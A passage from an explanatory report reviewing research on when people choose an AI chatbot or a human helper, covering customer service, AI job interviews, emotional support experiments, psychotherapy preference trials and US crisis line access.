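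Customers may also object to a company's reasons for using a chatbot, which isn't quite the same as disliking machines. *Insights from Customers' Chats with Bots and Human Agents* (Astvansh, 2025) reviews research by Castelo and colleagues in which customers rated service from bots lower because they believed the company was saving money at their expense. The difference disappeared when the company shared the savings through a lower price, and it reversed when the bot gave better service than the human.

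### What persuades people to try the chatbot

Kagan and colleagues tested two inexpensive ways to get more people to choose the chatbot. One was to show the average total time for each route on the choice screen. This raised the chatbot's share by up to 20 percentage points when times were long, but made no significant difference when they were short.

Participants could have worked out everything on the screen themselves, because they already had the success rate and all the waiting times. Some of what looked like gatekeeper aversion may therefore have been difficulty with the arithmetic. Showing the average may also have drawn attention away from the risk of a long wait. For the customer with 15 minutes of lunch break left, "6.5 minutes on average" would be accurate but misleading unless she also learned that three in ten customers need 17 minutes.

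The other remedy was an honest chatbot, which admitted when it couldn't solve a problem. When times were short, the share of people choosing it was about 5 to 10 percentage points higher than for a version that always offered a solution, right or wrong. When times were long, honesty made no significant difference. Outside an experiment, honesty also matters because a customer who believes a wrong answer won't go on to ask an employee.

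Kagan and colleagues also used a mathematical model to estimate what would happen if customers whose chatbot had failed got a shorter wait for an employee than those who had asked for one directly. Making the wait only 10% shorter could save a company up to 14.7% of its staffing costs, more than either of the other measures. Combining all three could save up to 19.7%. But giving these customers priority makes people who choose an employee at the start wait longer, including those who correctly judge that the chatbot can't help them.

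### When the task changes the choice

Chats from an American footwear retailer give some idea of which problems people take to an employee. Astvansh obtained 545,987 of them, dating from September 2020 to August 2021, and analysed 478,781. The retailer's basic chatbot could answer simple questions. Of the conversations it started, it passed 22% to an employee, either because it didn't understand the customer or because the customer asked for a person.

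Customers wrote about orders, coupons, products, shipping, accounts and payments. Shipping and payment were topics in the employees' messages but not in the chatbot's. Astvansh concludes that customers prefer an employee when they want detailed information, as with shipping, or have to discuss something sensitive, as with payment.

That may be true of payments, but the data don't show it directly. The same pattern would appear if the chatbot had no prepared answers about shipping or payment, whatever customers preferred. Finding a parcel mostly means looking up a record, and many people would presumably let a machine do that if it could. The retailer also didn't let customers choose between the chatbot and an employee at the start, and some of the employee-only chats took place before the chatbot launched in December 2020.

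Embarrassment changes preferences much more clearly. *When consumers would prefer a chatbot over a person* (Grabmeier, 2024) describes an experiment by Jin, Walker and Reczek in which 386 students imagined buying medicine from one of two online stores, one with human service agents and the other with chatbots. For hay fever medicine, 91% chose the store with human agents, but for diarrhoea medicine, 81% chose the store with chatbots.

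The same people can evidently prefer a human for one purchase and a machine for another, which is hard to explain if algorithm aversion is a fixed attitude. Jin and colleagues again argue that this is because customers don't expect a chatbot to judge them. In another of their experiments, people who cared about how their skin looked answered questions from a skincare brand. Of those who thought they were talking to a chatbot, 62% gave their email address to get a free sample, compared with 38% of those who thought they were talking to a person.

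A chatbot loses some of this advantage when it seems human. Participants were less willing to receive information about an embarrassing product from a chatbot that used emotional language and a cartoon of a person than from one with a plain speech bubble, although both said they were chatbots. Roddel (2025), in *Consumers prefer dealing with chatbots over humans when buying ‘embarrassing’ products online*, reports that people who fear embarrassment tend to assume a helper is human when its identity is unclear. Several of these experiments used imagined purchases, though, and a customer with a real illness may put up with embarrassment to get a pharmacist's advice.

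### A real choice with a job at stake

The largest test of an actual choice at the start of a conversation comes from job interviews, where the person or machine asks questions instead of helping with a problem. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel studied 70,000 applicants for real jobs. The jobs were in customer service, and the researchers randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hidden Cost of Choice in AI Hiring*.

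Of job applicants given a choice between an AI and a human interviewer, 78% chose the AI, according to Poets&Quants for Execs' *AI Did The Job Interview. The Results Shocked Everyone*. Applicants could book AI interviews sooner, and eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* mentions convenience as a possible reason. Most chose the AI even though applicants rated it as less natural than a human interviewer and about 7% of AI interviews had technical problems.

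Choosing the AI interview also didn't add a stage that applicants could otherwise have skipped, because human recruiters assessed the interviews and made the hiring decisions in every group. Kagan and colleagues' participants were put off by an extra stage of that kind.

Applicants may feel differently about a machine that makes the decision. For *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) asked 1,919 American job seekers to choose between hypothetical systems for screening applications. Human involvement affected their choices about as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%, though no real applications depended on those choices. The two results are compatible if people are happy to talk to a machine as long as a person makes the decision. In customer service, a customer could then reasonably let a chatbot record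 the details of a dispute and still want an employee to rule on it.

### What opinion polls can and can't show

Polls seem to show a much stronger demand for people. Gartner (2026), a research and advisory company, surveyed 3,566 business and private customers in February and March 2026, and 87% said that access to a human agent is essential when companies use generative AI in customer service. This doesn't mean that 87% would choose a person at the start, because a customer can want access to a person and still try the chatbot first.

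The same survey found that 49% of respondents would have been willing to use a chatbot in their latest contact with a company if it had provided one, but only 7% used a chatbot or digital assistant. Gartner attributes this gap to bad experiences, and only 27% said they would try a chatbot again after a negative one. Some of the gap must also come from companies that didn't provide a chatbot.

Use has hardly changed in three years, even though chatbots have improved a lot. In a smaller survey of 497 customers, Gartner (2023) found that 8% had used a chatbot in their latest contact and that a quarter of those would use it again. People may still be judging company chatbots by the ones that failed them years ago. Kagan and colleagues' participants chose the chatbot more often if they had used one before, though this may be because people who like chatbots use them more.

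Gartner reports that customers were about three times more likely to use outside AI tools than a company's own chatbot to resolve a service problem, so they don't seem to object to AI in general. An outside tool can explain how to dispute a charge but usually can't open the dispute in the company's system, so customers may still need to contact the company afterwards. They may accept this because they chose the tool themselves and find it useful.

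A poll's wording can also make the same result look better or worse. Qualtrics' *AI-Powered Customer Service Fails at Four Times the Rate of Other Tasks* (2025), a press release from a company that sells customer-feedback software, emphasises that nearly one in five people who had used AI for customer service saw no benefit from it, which implies that about four in five saw at least some.

Forcing people to use a chatbot seems to put them off more than offering one. According to Gartner, customers who go through several failed AI interactions before reaching a person are less likely to use that tool again. When the survey asked unwilling customers what might change their minds, the most common answer was being able to switch to a human agent. The time calculation helps explain this answer, since a customer who can switch loses 2 minutes if the chatbot fails, but one who can't may never get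 the problem solved.

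## Which helper do people choose for emotional support, and does getting it matter?

Someone who wants to talk about a breakup or a bad week may not have a problem that a helper can solve, so a quick answer matters less than it does with a lost parcel. People's preference between human and machine help is also less clear. In two recent sets of experiments, researchers asked people to choose between a human and an AI for emotional support. Most choices went to the human in one set and to the AI in the other.

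Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht report the first set of studies in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*. In three of the four studies, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as going to visit their father and learning that he had just died. For each situation, they chose between a deck of cards marked "HUMAN" and one marked "AI", then read a reply that actually came from that source. In the fourth study, participants described six situations from their own lives and chose whether a human or an AI should respond to each, knowing they would later get real replies to two of them.

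| Situations | Who wrote the human replies | Choices that went to the human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined, all painful | Research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| Imagined, all painful | Research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| Imagined, good and bad | Writers picked for their empathy, including crisis responders | 62.1% | 0.21 |
| Participants' own, good and bad | Other people recruited online | 58.4% | 0.26 |

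In every study, people chose the human more often but rated the AI's replies higher, which Wenger and colleagues call a paradox. The ratings, on a seven-point scale, measure the overall quality of the reply in the first study and how heard it made people feel in the others.

Part of the paradox may arise because participants rated only replies from the source they had chosen, so the AI was rated only when someone had wanted an AI. Preferences also varied between people, which the averages don't show. In the fourth study, 48% of people chose the human for most of their situations, 26% chose the AI for most, and 26% split their choices evenly.

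For the second set of experiments, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues recruited 1,951 people across three studies. Each person recalled a significant emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather talk about it with an AI companion or with another participant. In the first study, 75.5% chose the AI, compared with 69.6% in the second and 63.2% in the third.

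### Why the majorities differ

Shi and colleagues suggest that their participants faced a different choice from those in Wenger and colleagues' study. Wenger's team offered a single written reply, while Shi's team offered a conversation in which a stranger could ask questions and react to the answers. People who expect a conversation may worry more about what the other person will think of them. This explanation is plausible, but neither team tested it by varying the length of the exchange.

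Most of Wenger's participants were imagining a situation and had nothing of their own to hide, which might also matter. That can't be the whole explanation, because those who described their own lives still chose the human 58.4% of the time. The wording may have played a part too, since a card marked "HUMAN" lets people picture a kind and attentive listener, whereas "another participant" is a stranger taking the same survey.

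Shi's second and third studies had nearly the same design, and the share of people who chose the AI fell between autumn 2025 and spring 2026, so a growing preference for AI doesn't explain the difference.

People's choices depend much more on which human they have in mind. In a fourth study, Shi and colleagues asked 981 people whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, without saying that the human would be a stranger. This time 82.1% chose a human and 25.4% chose a chatbot, with some choosing both. Similarly, *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (2026) found that the vast majority of 1,805 US adults said they would turn first to family or friends when they had a mental health concern.

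The person behind a "Talk to a person" button is nearly always a stranger, though perhaps a trained one, rather than a friend or relative. A comparison between an AI and a stranger is therefore closer to the choice such a service offers than a poll about "humans" is. Some users also have no friend to turn to, or don't want to turn to one. In the US survey, 13.1% said they would turn to no one.

### How long people will wait for a person

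A human helper usually takes longer to reply, but some people accept a long delay. In their experiments on the label penalty, Rubin and colleagues (2025) also let participants choose between an immediate AI reply and a later human one. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care*, many chose to wait because they expected a human to understand them better, share their feelings, care more and make them less lonely. Some would wait for a human who would only read their story and not reply. Those who chose the AI mostly wanted a fast answer or were curious.

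Accounts differ on how long people would wait for a human response. Neuroscience News' *People Prefer Human Empathy, Even When AI Says the Same Thing*, which reproduces a university announcement, mentions "days or weeks". The magazine Nautilus, covering a talk by Anat Perry, who led the research, reports that 40% of people were willing to wait up to two years, while the other 60% preferred to hear from the chatbot right away.

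Remarkably, four in ten people would put up with such a delay for a stranger's reply, which suggests that they wanted someone to know what had happened to them more than they wanted relief. But most people chose the AI when a human reply was that slow, even in research that its university presented as evidence of a preference for humans. Some who said they would wait might also not do so in practice, since somebody who can't sleep after an argument may be less patient than a survey participant recalling one.

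In the same experiments, when the AI wrote replies that mainly showed understanding, participants rated them almost equally whether they thought the author was a human or an AI. When the replies emphasised shared feeling or concern, participants found them more empathic if they thought a human had written them. Talking to a machine may therefore be nearly as good for someone who wants help making sense of a quarrel, but less so for someone who wants somebody to care about it.

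### What people expect from each helper

Shi and colleagues asked participants in their first three studies what they expected from each helper. The answers, on seven-point scales, differed sharply between those who chose the AI and those who chose a person:

| What people expected | Those who chose the AI | Those who chose a person |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional support | Person better by 0.10 | Person better by 2.24 |
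| Freedom from judgement | AI better by 1.93 | No significant difference |
| Confidentiality | AI better by 1.04 | Person better by 0.97 |
| Useful advice | AI better by 0.63 | Person better by 1.26 |

People who chose the AI expected it not to judge them, but they didn't expect it to be more comforting than a human. People who chose a human expected a human to be far more comforting than the AI, and they weren't especially worried about judgement. Expected emotional support predicted the choice best, closely followed by expected judgement, while advice and confidentiality mattered less.

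These expectations were partly wrong. In the second and third studies, participants then had a conversation and rated it on the same scales. Those who talked to a person found that person much less judgemental than expected (by 1.23 points), and those who talked to the AI found it more supportive than expected (by 1.07 points). Participants who had chosen a person and got one received less emotional support than they had hoped for (by 0.69 points).

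Some people avoid human help because they overestimate how harshly a stranger will judge them, and others avoid AI because they underestimate how supportive it can sound. Better information at the point of choice could correct both errors. Confidentiality is a separate concern because it depends on who stores and reads the conversation. The researchers promised confidentiality with either helper, but a real service may keep records of conversations with both.

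### When people get the helper they did not choose

In those two studies, after participants chose a helper, Shi and colleagues randomly assigned them either an AI or another participant, regardless of their choice, and told them which it was. Each participant then exchanged text messages with their helper for five minutes about the experience they had recalled. The AI was GPT-4o in one study and Claude Opus 4.6 in the other, and human and AI helpers had the same instructions to be supportive and empathetic.

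This produced four groups, two of which got the helper they chose. The table compares each group's satisfaction, on a seven-point scale, with that of people who chose a person and got one. The figure for those who chose the AI but got a person is calculated from the differences Shi's team report between the other groups.

| Chose | Talked to | Number of people | Difference in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
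| AI | AI | 358 | +1.30 |
| AI | Person | 258 | +0.08 |
| Person | AI | 171 | +0.52 |
| Person | Person | 157 | 0 (the baseline) |

Getting the AI mattered a lot for people who wanted it. Those who got it were 1.22 points more satisfied than those who got a person instead. They also enjoyed the conversation more, felt more empathy and were more eager to continue.

People who wanted a human helper did not measurably benefit from getting one. Their ratings of enjoyment, felt empathy and desire to continue were similar with either helper. They were about half a point more satisfied with the AI, though this difference was statistically significant only when the researchers combined the two studies. The phrase "only when chosen" in the paper's title is therefore slightly too strong, since it describes the AI's advantage on the other three measures but not on satisfaction.

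The experiment can't establish whether choosing the AI made the conversation with it better, because the researchers randomised the helper but not the preference. People who chose the AI presumably liked AI more to begin with, and they might have rated it just as highly if nobody had asked them to choose. The AI didn't seem to treat them any better. When another language model graded the AI's messages for empathy, the scores were no different for people who had chosen the AI than for people who hadn't, so the same level of empathy meant more to people who wanted to hear from an AI.

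The result for human help may also have been weak because the helpers were untrained strangers who wrote an average of about 15 words per message, while the AI wrote about 57. Participants also wrote more to the AI than to the person. Someone who presses "Talk to a person" on a support service would expect more than a few short lines from another survey participant.

In Wenger and colleagues' studies, the AI's lead was much smaller when the human replies came from especially empathic writers and crisis responders than when they came from research assistants. Participants also felt more heard when a reply seemed to have taken more effort. In two of the studies, perceived effort affected ratings of human replies more than ratings of AI replies, but participants generally saw more effort in the AI replies. A service that offers a choice and then has hurried staff send short answers is likely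 to waste the main advantage of human help.

Trained therapists may do even better. *AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (2026) reports a trial in which young adults all believed they were talking to an AI, although some were talking to a human therapist. The two groups were similarly satisfied with how well the therapy worked, but participants rated the human therapists higher on emotional support and on prompting deeper reflection, even without knowing they were human.

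Ratings taken right after a five-minute chat also leave out most of what support is for, such as helping people feel better the next morning, make up with a friend or look for further help. Participants couldn't end the conversation early, though users of a real service can if they dislike the helper they are given.

### How one conversation changes the next choice

After the five minutes, Shi and colleagues asked participants whom they would choose the next time they had a significant emotional experience. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI over a human stranger, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. This pattern held whichever helper people had originally wanted. The researchers call this path dependence, meaning that earlier experiences influence later choices.

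Most of the gap of almost 25 points arose because people who talked to a human became less likely to choose the AI. Before the conversation, about 62% of this group had chosen the AI, and that share fell by about 17 points. Among those who talked to the AI, about 68% had chosen it beforehand, and that share rose by only about 2 points. Five minutes with an untrained stranger apparently shifted people's choices more than five minutes with a chatbot.

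That result fits the finding that strangers were less judgemental than people had feared. It should also encourage services that worry nobody will choose a human, because people who try one once may be more willing to do so again. But the effect could be short-lived, since participants answered immediately after the conversation. Some may also have asked for the other helper next time because they hadn't got the one they wanted.

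In the fourth study, which the researchers ran with OpenAI, 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked, and asked them at the beginning and end whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues.

| What people discussed with ChatGPT | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
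|---|---|---|
| Personal topics | 31.6%, then 43.2% | 82.6%, then 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9%, then 34.4% | 80.5%, then 75.1% |
| Non-personal topics | 20.2%, then 19.0% | 83.1%, then 81.6% |
| All participants | 25.4%, then 31.9% | 82.1%, then 76.5% |

Talking to a chatbot every day about their lives seems to make people somewhat more inclined to confide in it, but using it for recipes or spreadsheets doesn't seem to have that effect. The group with a free choice of topic was the closest to ordinary use. Its preference for AI rose almost as much as the personal-topic group's, even though only about 10% of its conversations were for emotional support. Its preference for humans fell less than the personal-topic group's, and the fall did not differ significantly from the non-personal group's.

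People whose ChatGPT conversations contained more validation of their feelings, affection and empathy were more likely to choose an AI at the end. Warm replies may not have caused the change, because people who confide more will also receive more of them. Sharing problems and seeking support predicted the later preference about as strongly as warm replies did.

The drift is modest. Even in the group that discussed personal topics, 72% would still choose a human after a month. Participants reported a preference, which may not match whom they really turn to. The researchers analysed fewer than half of the 2,539 people who enrolled, mainly because many missed daily tasks or surveys. People who tired of talking to a chatbot are therefore probably underrepresented. The study also had no group that avoided AI altogether.

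Still, the drift means that an opening choice may partly reflect which helper users have been getting. If a support service makes AI its default and more people are choosing it a year later, the service might conclude that its users preferred AI all along, even though some came to prefer it because they kept getting it. The lab results suggest that defaulting to human help could shift preferences toward humans.

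### Being asked and being matched

Shi and colleagues asked all their participants to choose a helper, as did Wenger and colleagues. Neither study had a comparison group that was given a helper without being asked, so the results can't show whether offering the choice does any good. A service needs to know that before it adds the choice to its chat window.

Researchers in psychotherapy have studied this problem for much longer, usually by asking whether patients prefer medication or therapy, or one kind of therapy over another. Johnson, Radunz and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes*, describe a problem with fully randomised preference trials. In these trials, researchers ask all patients what they prefer and then allocate treatments at random, as Shi's team did with helpers. Patients who don't get what they asked for may become discouraged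 and do worse, so an apparent benefit of honouring a preference may partly reflect the harm of asking for one and then ignoring it.

A doubly randomised trial avoids this. Researchers randomly select which patients can choose their treatment, then randomly assign a treatment to the rest. They can then compare people who had a choice with people who never expected one. For emotional support, researchers would show the two buttons to only some visitors and randomly give the rest a human or an AI. The experiment on job interviews came close to this design.

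Three reviews have combined the psychotherapy trials. The earliest is *The impact of accommodating client preference in psychotherapy* (Swift, Callahan and colleagues, 2018). Windle and colleagues took a similar approach in *Association of Patient Treatment Preference With Dropout and Clinical Outcomes* (2020), and Johnson and colleagues later applied stricter rules about which trials to combine.

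| Review | Trials and patients | Effect on dropout | Effect on symptoms or other outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swift and colleagues | 53 studies, over 16,000 clients | Odds 1.79 times as high without the preferred treatment | Somewhat better with it (0.28 standard deviations) |
| Windle and colleagues | 29 articles, 5,294 patients | Risk 38% lower with the preferred treatment | No significant link with depression, anxiety or remission |
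| Johnson and colleagues | 30 studies, 7,055 patients, with the weakest designs left out of the calculations | Odds 1.46 times as high without a choice or the preferred treatment | Depression slightly better with it (0.17 standard deviations) |

All three reviews found that patients drop out less often when they get the treatment they prefer. If 20 out of 100 patients drop out when they get their preferred treatment, an odds ratio of 1.46 means that about 27 out of 100 drop out when they don't. The effect on symptoms is smaller and less certain. A difference of 0.17 standard deviations means that a random patient who got their preferred treatment would do better than a random patient who didn't about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Windle and colleagues also found that patients who got their preferred treatment had a better working relationship with their therapist.

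There is less evidence on whether offering people a choice helps them. Johnson and colleagues found seven doubly randomised trials for depression, of which three showed a benefit from offering a choice and four showed none. Three such trials that measured anxiety and one on binge eating also showed no benefit. Results were better for starting treatment, which more patients did when they could choose in three of five doubly randomised trials. Only a fifth of the studies in the review were of high quality, and hardly any involved young people.

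These findings make it risky to dismiss human help on the basis of the five-minute chats. In psychotherapy, the clearest benefit of honouring a preference is that people are more likely to stay, but Shi's participants had to stay whether they liked their helper or not. Someone who asks for a person and gets an AI might rate the conversation well and never come back. This is uncertain, because preferring therapy to tablets isn't quite the same as preferring a human to a machine.

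The strength of a preference may matter as well. In one of the depression trials, how strongly patients preferred a treatment helped predict whether they started it and kept to it, but not whether their depression improved. With only two buttons, someone who slightly prefers a human and someone who would never confide in a machine both press "Talk to a person", so a short-staffed service can't tell which of them would leave if offered the AI instead.

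### People who have used both

Participants in the lab had to choose between two helpers based on what they expected, but people who have already used both can draw on experience. Franze, Lushington and Loetscher (2026), in *Conversational AI or a human professional for mental health advice*, surveyed 500 Australian adults in July 2025. Of these, 118 had discussed their mental health with a general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, and 82 who had also seen a mental health professional compared the two.

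Survey respondents preferred professionals for accuracy, privacy, emotional support and the feeling of being understood. They strongly preferred AI for cost and ease of access, and had no clear preference for how simply each explained things. The professionals in this survey were counsellors, psychologists and others whom people had consulted about their own difficulties, which may be why they did so much better than the strangers in Shi's experiments.

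When Franze and colleagues asked what these people would use in an ideal world, 52.4% wanted both, 26.8% wanted only professionals and 19.5% wanted only AI. One person wanted neither. Fear of judgement came up here too. One participant wrote that some things are "too personal to talk to a human", and another had felt judged by a professional and found them useless. Those who wanted both often said the AI would give immediate help when things got bad, while the professional would work through the problem over months.

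The 82 people are a small group, and all of them had tried both kinds of help. The survey therefore leaves out people who had seen a therapist but would never confide in a chatbot, and people who talk to a chatbot because they have never been able to see a therapist. The phrase "in an ideal world" also excludes cost and waiting lists, the main reasons these people gave for liking AI.

Even so, more than half of them wouldn't want to give up either human or machine help, which is awkward for a service that presents the two as alternatives. For these users, a choice at the start works better if it settles only who they talk to first, and if they keep their place in the queue for a person when they choose the AI.

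## Can a person in distress be asked to choose?

Most people in the experiments on emotional support were calm enough to fill in a survey when they chose a helper. Someone who opens a support service because he is thinking of killing himself may be in a far worse state when he sees the same two buttons, "Chat with AI" and "Talk to a person".

Asking a person in distress to choose could burden them in three ways. Deciding takes effort they may not be able to spare, stress may lead them to decide badly, and they may blame themselves for their choice if things go wrong afterwards. Most of the evidence on these burdens comes from medicine and laboratory psychology, where people faced decisions quite unlike choosing between human and machine help on a screen.

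### The effort of deciding

Many seriously ill people would rather not make their own medical decisions. *Doctors as Appointed Fiduciaries*, an ethics paper that proposes letting patients formally hand decisions to their doctor, cites a survey of just over 2,000 Americans with chronic conditions. In that survey, 69% preferred to leave decisions about their care to the doctor. The paper also cites work suggesting that the sicker people are, the less they want to decide.

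Studies of cancer patients have found similar results. In *Decision-Making Preferences among Advanced Cancer Patients in a Palliative Setting in Jordan*, 40.5% of 200 patients wanted the doctor to decide, 35% wanted to share the decision and 24.5% wanted to decide for themselves. *The Treatment Decision-making Preferences of Patients with Prostate Cancer Should Be Recorded* pools four surveys with 7,169 patients. Patients whose cancer had not spread and those with a better quality of life were more likely to want an active role in treatment decisions.

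People's wishes vary too much for a service to assume that a sick person wants someone else to decide. Surveys of prostate cancer patients have put the share who preferred a passive role anywhere from 8% to 58%. The answers also depend on what researchers ask. According to *Congruence between patients' preferred and perceived participation in medical decision-making*, a research review, patients often wanted a passive role in 12 of 29 groups when asked about decisions in general, but in only 2 of 22 groups when asked about a specific treatment. People may be more willing to leave decisions to the doctor in general than to give up a particular one.

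Some patients also get less say than they want. *A Survey Study of Patient‐Physician Communication and Treatment Decision‐Making Preference* covers people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. At the start of treatment, their most common preference was to decide together with a physician (44.5%), but the most common practice was to leave everything to the physician (33.2%).

Pressing one of two buttons takes much less effort than choosing a cancer treatment and requires no medical knowledge. The bigger difference is who decides if the user doesn't. In *Medical information and decision-making in palliative cancer*, patients who found it burdensome to be asked to decide could leave the decision to a doctor they trusted. A user who ignores both buttons leaves it to whoever set the default, and a company may have made the AI the default because it is cheaper. The research on patients is a good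 reason to let people in distress skip the question, provided that the default is what a trustworthy adviser would have picked for them.

### Deciding badly under stress

Stress impairs some of the abilities people use to make decisions. *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (2016), a meta-analysis combining the results of many experiments, found that acute stress weakened working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and cognitive flexibility (switching from one way of thinking to another).

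Two short labels put little strain on working memory, but a careful service may also want to include the expected wait, who can read the conversation and what happens if the chatbot fails. These details would help a customer with a disputed charge, but a person in crisis may be unable to keep them in mind and compare the options. Cognitive flexibility may matter more once the conversation has started, because someone who has picked the wrong helper has to notice and switch. An obvious button for reaching a person would make switching easier.

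Stress may not push people towards whichever helper answers first, which is nearly always the AI. Researchers study this kind of impatience by offering people a smaller sum of money soon or a larger sum later. *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* combined 11 studies of such choices and found no consistent difference between people under stress and people who weren't. This was true whether the money was real or hypothetical, and whatever kind of stress the researchers used.

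This is some reassurance that a person under stress can still choose to wait. But money is a poor substitute for comfort, and the meta-analysis doesn't settle whether stress affects choices about other rewards or choices by people with particular psychiatric conditions. Researchers also can't ethically cause anything like a suicidal crisis in a laboratory. A depressed person might choose the AI because he feels he would be wasting a counsellor's time, which an experiment with money wouldn't detect.

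### Blaming oneself afterwards

The strongest evidence that choosing can hurt comes from parents whose babies died in intensive care after a decision to limit life support. In *Tragic Choices*, Botti, Orfali and Iyengar (2009) analysed interviews with nine American and ten French parents or couples, held two to three months or more after the death. The American parents had made the decision themselves, while doctors had made it for the French parents.

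The American parents often spoke of guilt. One said she felt she had "played a part in an execution". None of the French parents mentioned guilt, and most expressed less grief. Most of the Americans seemed satisfied to have taken part in treatment decisions but wished they had not had to make this one. Some of the French parents, however, resented not being asked. Parents in both countries wanted full information.

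The two countries differed in other ways that could explain the contrast. French doctors told parents less about the alternatives, American parents saw staff change more often, and trust in doctors varies between cultures. Botti and colleagues therefore ran three experiments in which 468 Cornell University students in total imagined being the parents of a premature baby called Julie. Julie had a 40% chance of death or crippling brain damage if they continued treatment, and would certainly die if they withdrew it. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to choose for themselves or to read that the doctors had chosen.

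The table gives participants' negative feelings on a scale from 1 to 9. In all but the third row, the figures are for cases that ended in withdrawal.

| What the doctors told the parents | Parents decided | Doctors decided |
|---|---|---|
| Both options | 7.35 | 6.61 |
| Only the option the doctors had chosen | (not tested) | 7.53 |
| Both options, and the doctors, if they decided, continued treatment | 6.97 | 6.25 |
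| Both options, in a later experiment | 7.42 | 6.40 |
| Both options, but that nothing else could be done except withdraw treatment | 6.81 | 6.89 |

Choosing made people feel worse by about 0.7 to 1 point, even though those who chose were more confident that the decision was right. Botti and colleagues argue that this was because choosers saw themselves as the cause of the death. This fits the last row, where the doctors' advice made parents seem less responsible for the outcome and the gap disappeared. However, the advice made people who chose feel somewhat better and people whose doctors chose feel somewhat worse, so it may have done more than relieve parents of responsibility.

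Participants also disliked choosing but did not want to give it up. In the first experiment, those who decided rated their liking for their role 1.6 out of 9, compared with 6.5 for those whose doctors decided and explained both options. But when Botti and colleagues asked about swapping roles, those who had decided were less willing (2.7) than the others (4.8).

A choice between a chatbot and a counsellor is very different from this, because neither option leads to certain harm and a user who regrets the choice can usually change it within minutes. He would blame himself later only if he suffered a bad outcome and believed that the other helper would have prevented it. That could happen to someone who chose the chatbot because it was quicker and went on to harm himself, or to a mother who asked a chatbot about her son when she could have called a counsellor. Such cases would be rare, but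 these people would have a specific decision to regret because the service offered them the choice.

In the experiments, people whose doctors decided for them felt better than people who chose for themselves, but only if the doctors explained the alternative. A service that assigns a helper without telling the user why may therefore relieve him of the decision but not of the distress. A clear recommendation also seemed to make choosing somewhat less distressing. "We think you should talk to a person now" may be easier to answer than two equally prominent buttons, and it still lets the user refuse.

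### Why some people in distress should be asked

A person in crisis may feel that he has lost control of nearly everything, and asking what kind of help he wants gives him back a little control. It also makes him more likely to stay. Psychotherapy patients drop out less often when they get the treatment they prefer, and a crisis service can do little for someone who leaves the conversation.

Some people also have a reason to avoid a human helper. Those who chose the AI in Shi and colleagues' experiments mostly expected it not to judge them, and people who have felt judged by a professional may tell a machine what they would tell nobody else. Crisis lines raise a more serious worry, because staff can call the emergency services. In its report *The Problem with 988*, Trans Lifeline, a hotline for transgender people, accuses the main US crisis line of violating callers' consent. Trans Lifeline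 is not neutral, since it runs its own service, but a person who fears that a call will bring the police may well avoid a service that connects everyone to a counsellor.

People with milder problems tend to want both kinds of help. In *Artificial intelligence conversational agents in mental health*, Lee, Wright and colleagues (2025) interviewed 29 American adults with anxiety in the winter of 2022–23. Twenty-one had positive but hesitant views of AI systems for mental health care, often because human care is hard to get. Most wanted some human involvement. One recalled going through "400 chatbots" while trying to reach a real person about a problem with something like a bank account. The study excluded anyone who had ever attempted suicide, as mental health research often does for safety, so it left out the people for whom the choice matters most.

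The last argument is that, for some people, the alternative to a machine is nobody. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* reports that 13.1% of US adults under 50 said they would turn to no one, but this supports the argument less than it seems to. The full answer was "No one/I usually handle problems on my own", and anyone who picked it could not also pick another source of help, including AI. These people were therefore turning down chatbots as well as friends and doctors, at least as something they usually rely on. Some may prefer to cope alone.

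About 15% of people in the survey had no close friend to confide in, and they were no more likely than the rest to use AI for their mental health. People with symptoms of depression or anxiety were more likely to use it. Those who had thought about suicide in the past year were no more likely to use it, but their odds of being heavy users, who typically spent hours a week on it, were about 2.4 times as high. The survey can't show whether heavy use leads to suicidal thoughts or the thoughts lead to heavy use. Either way, a crisis counsellor would want to hear from many of the heaviest users.

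Half of the survey participants rated each kind of help for a time when they might have suicidal thoughts, and they rated human professionals about two points higher than AI on a seven-point scale. Even heavy users, who rated the two about equally for ordinary mental health concerns, preferred professionals when the concern was suicide. The survey came from a commercial panel and doesn't represent the whole country, and the preferences people report when calm may change in a crisis. Still, it suggests that most people in a crisis would press "Talk to a person" if they were able to make a choice at all.

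### What people meet when they contact a crisis line

Callers to the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline, the main US crisis line, already choose from a menu before anyone answers. They can pick the line for veterans, help in Spanish or a centre in their own state. People who use the online chat also fill in a short survey that includes their zip code. Every menu option leads to a person, so a caller who picks the wrong one still reaches someone trained to help. A wrong choice between buttons marked "AI" and "person" could do more harm.

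The wait after that choice is usually short. According to GAO's *Suicide Prevention* (2026), a report by the US government's audit office, a call moves to a national backup centre if a local centre hasn't answered it within about 2 minutes, and a text or chat moves after about 5 minutes. People who choose help in Spanish have no such limit and can face an open-ended wait, because the backup centres work only in English.

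Text and chat are less reliable than these rules suggest. According to Legis1's summary of the audit, answer rates ranged from about 82% to nearly 100% for texts and from about 70% to 99% for chats. Nextgov's *National crisis and support hotline operations remained consistent despite staffing cuts* (2026) reports that a later audit found steady answer rates for calls and texts in the 2025 financial year, but widely varying response times for texts and chats. Text and chat are the channels most like a chatbot, and a person who types "I can't do this any more" may wait several minutes for a reply.

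Some people give up before anyone answers. In early 2024, SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the 988 Lifeline, reported in its *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics* that callers abandoned 19% of their calls to a specialised service for LGBTQ+ young people, which has since closed. The average wait was only 51 seconds. These figures don't show how many callers lost their nerve, felt better or got tired of waiting. The published wait also leaves out the time before callers choose from the menu.

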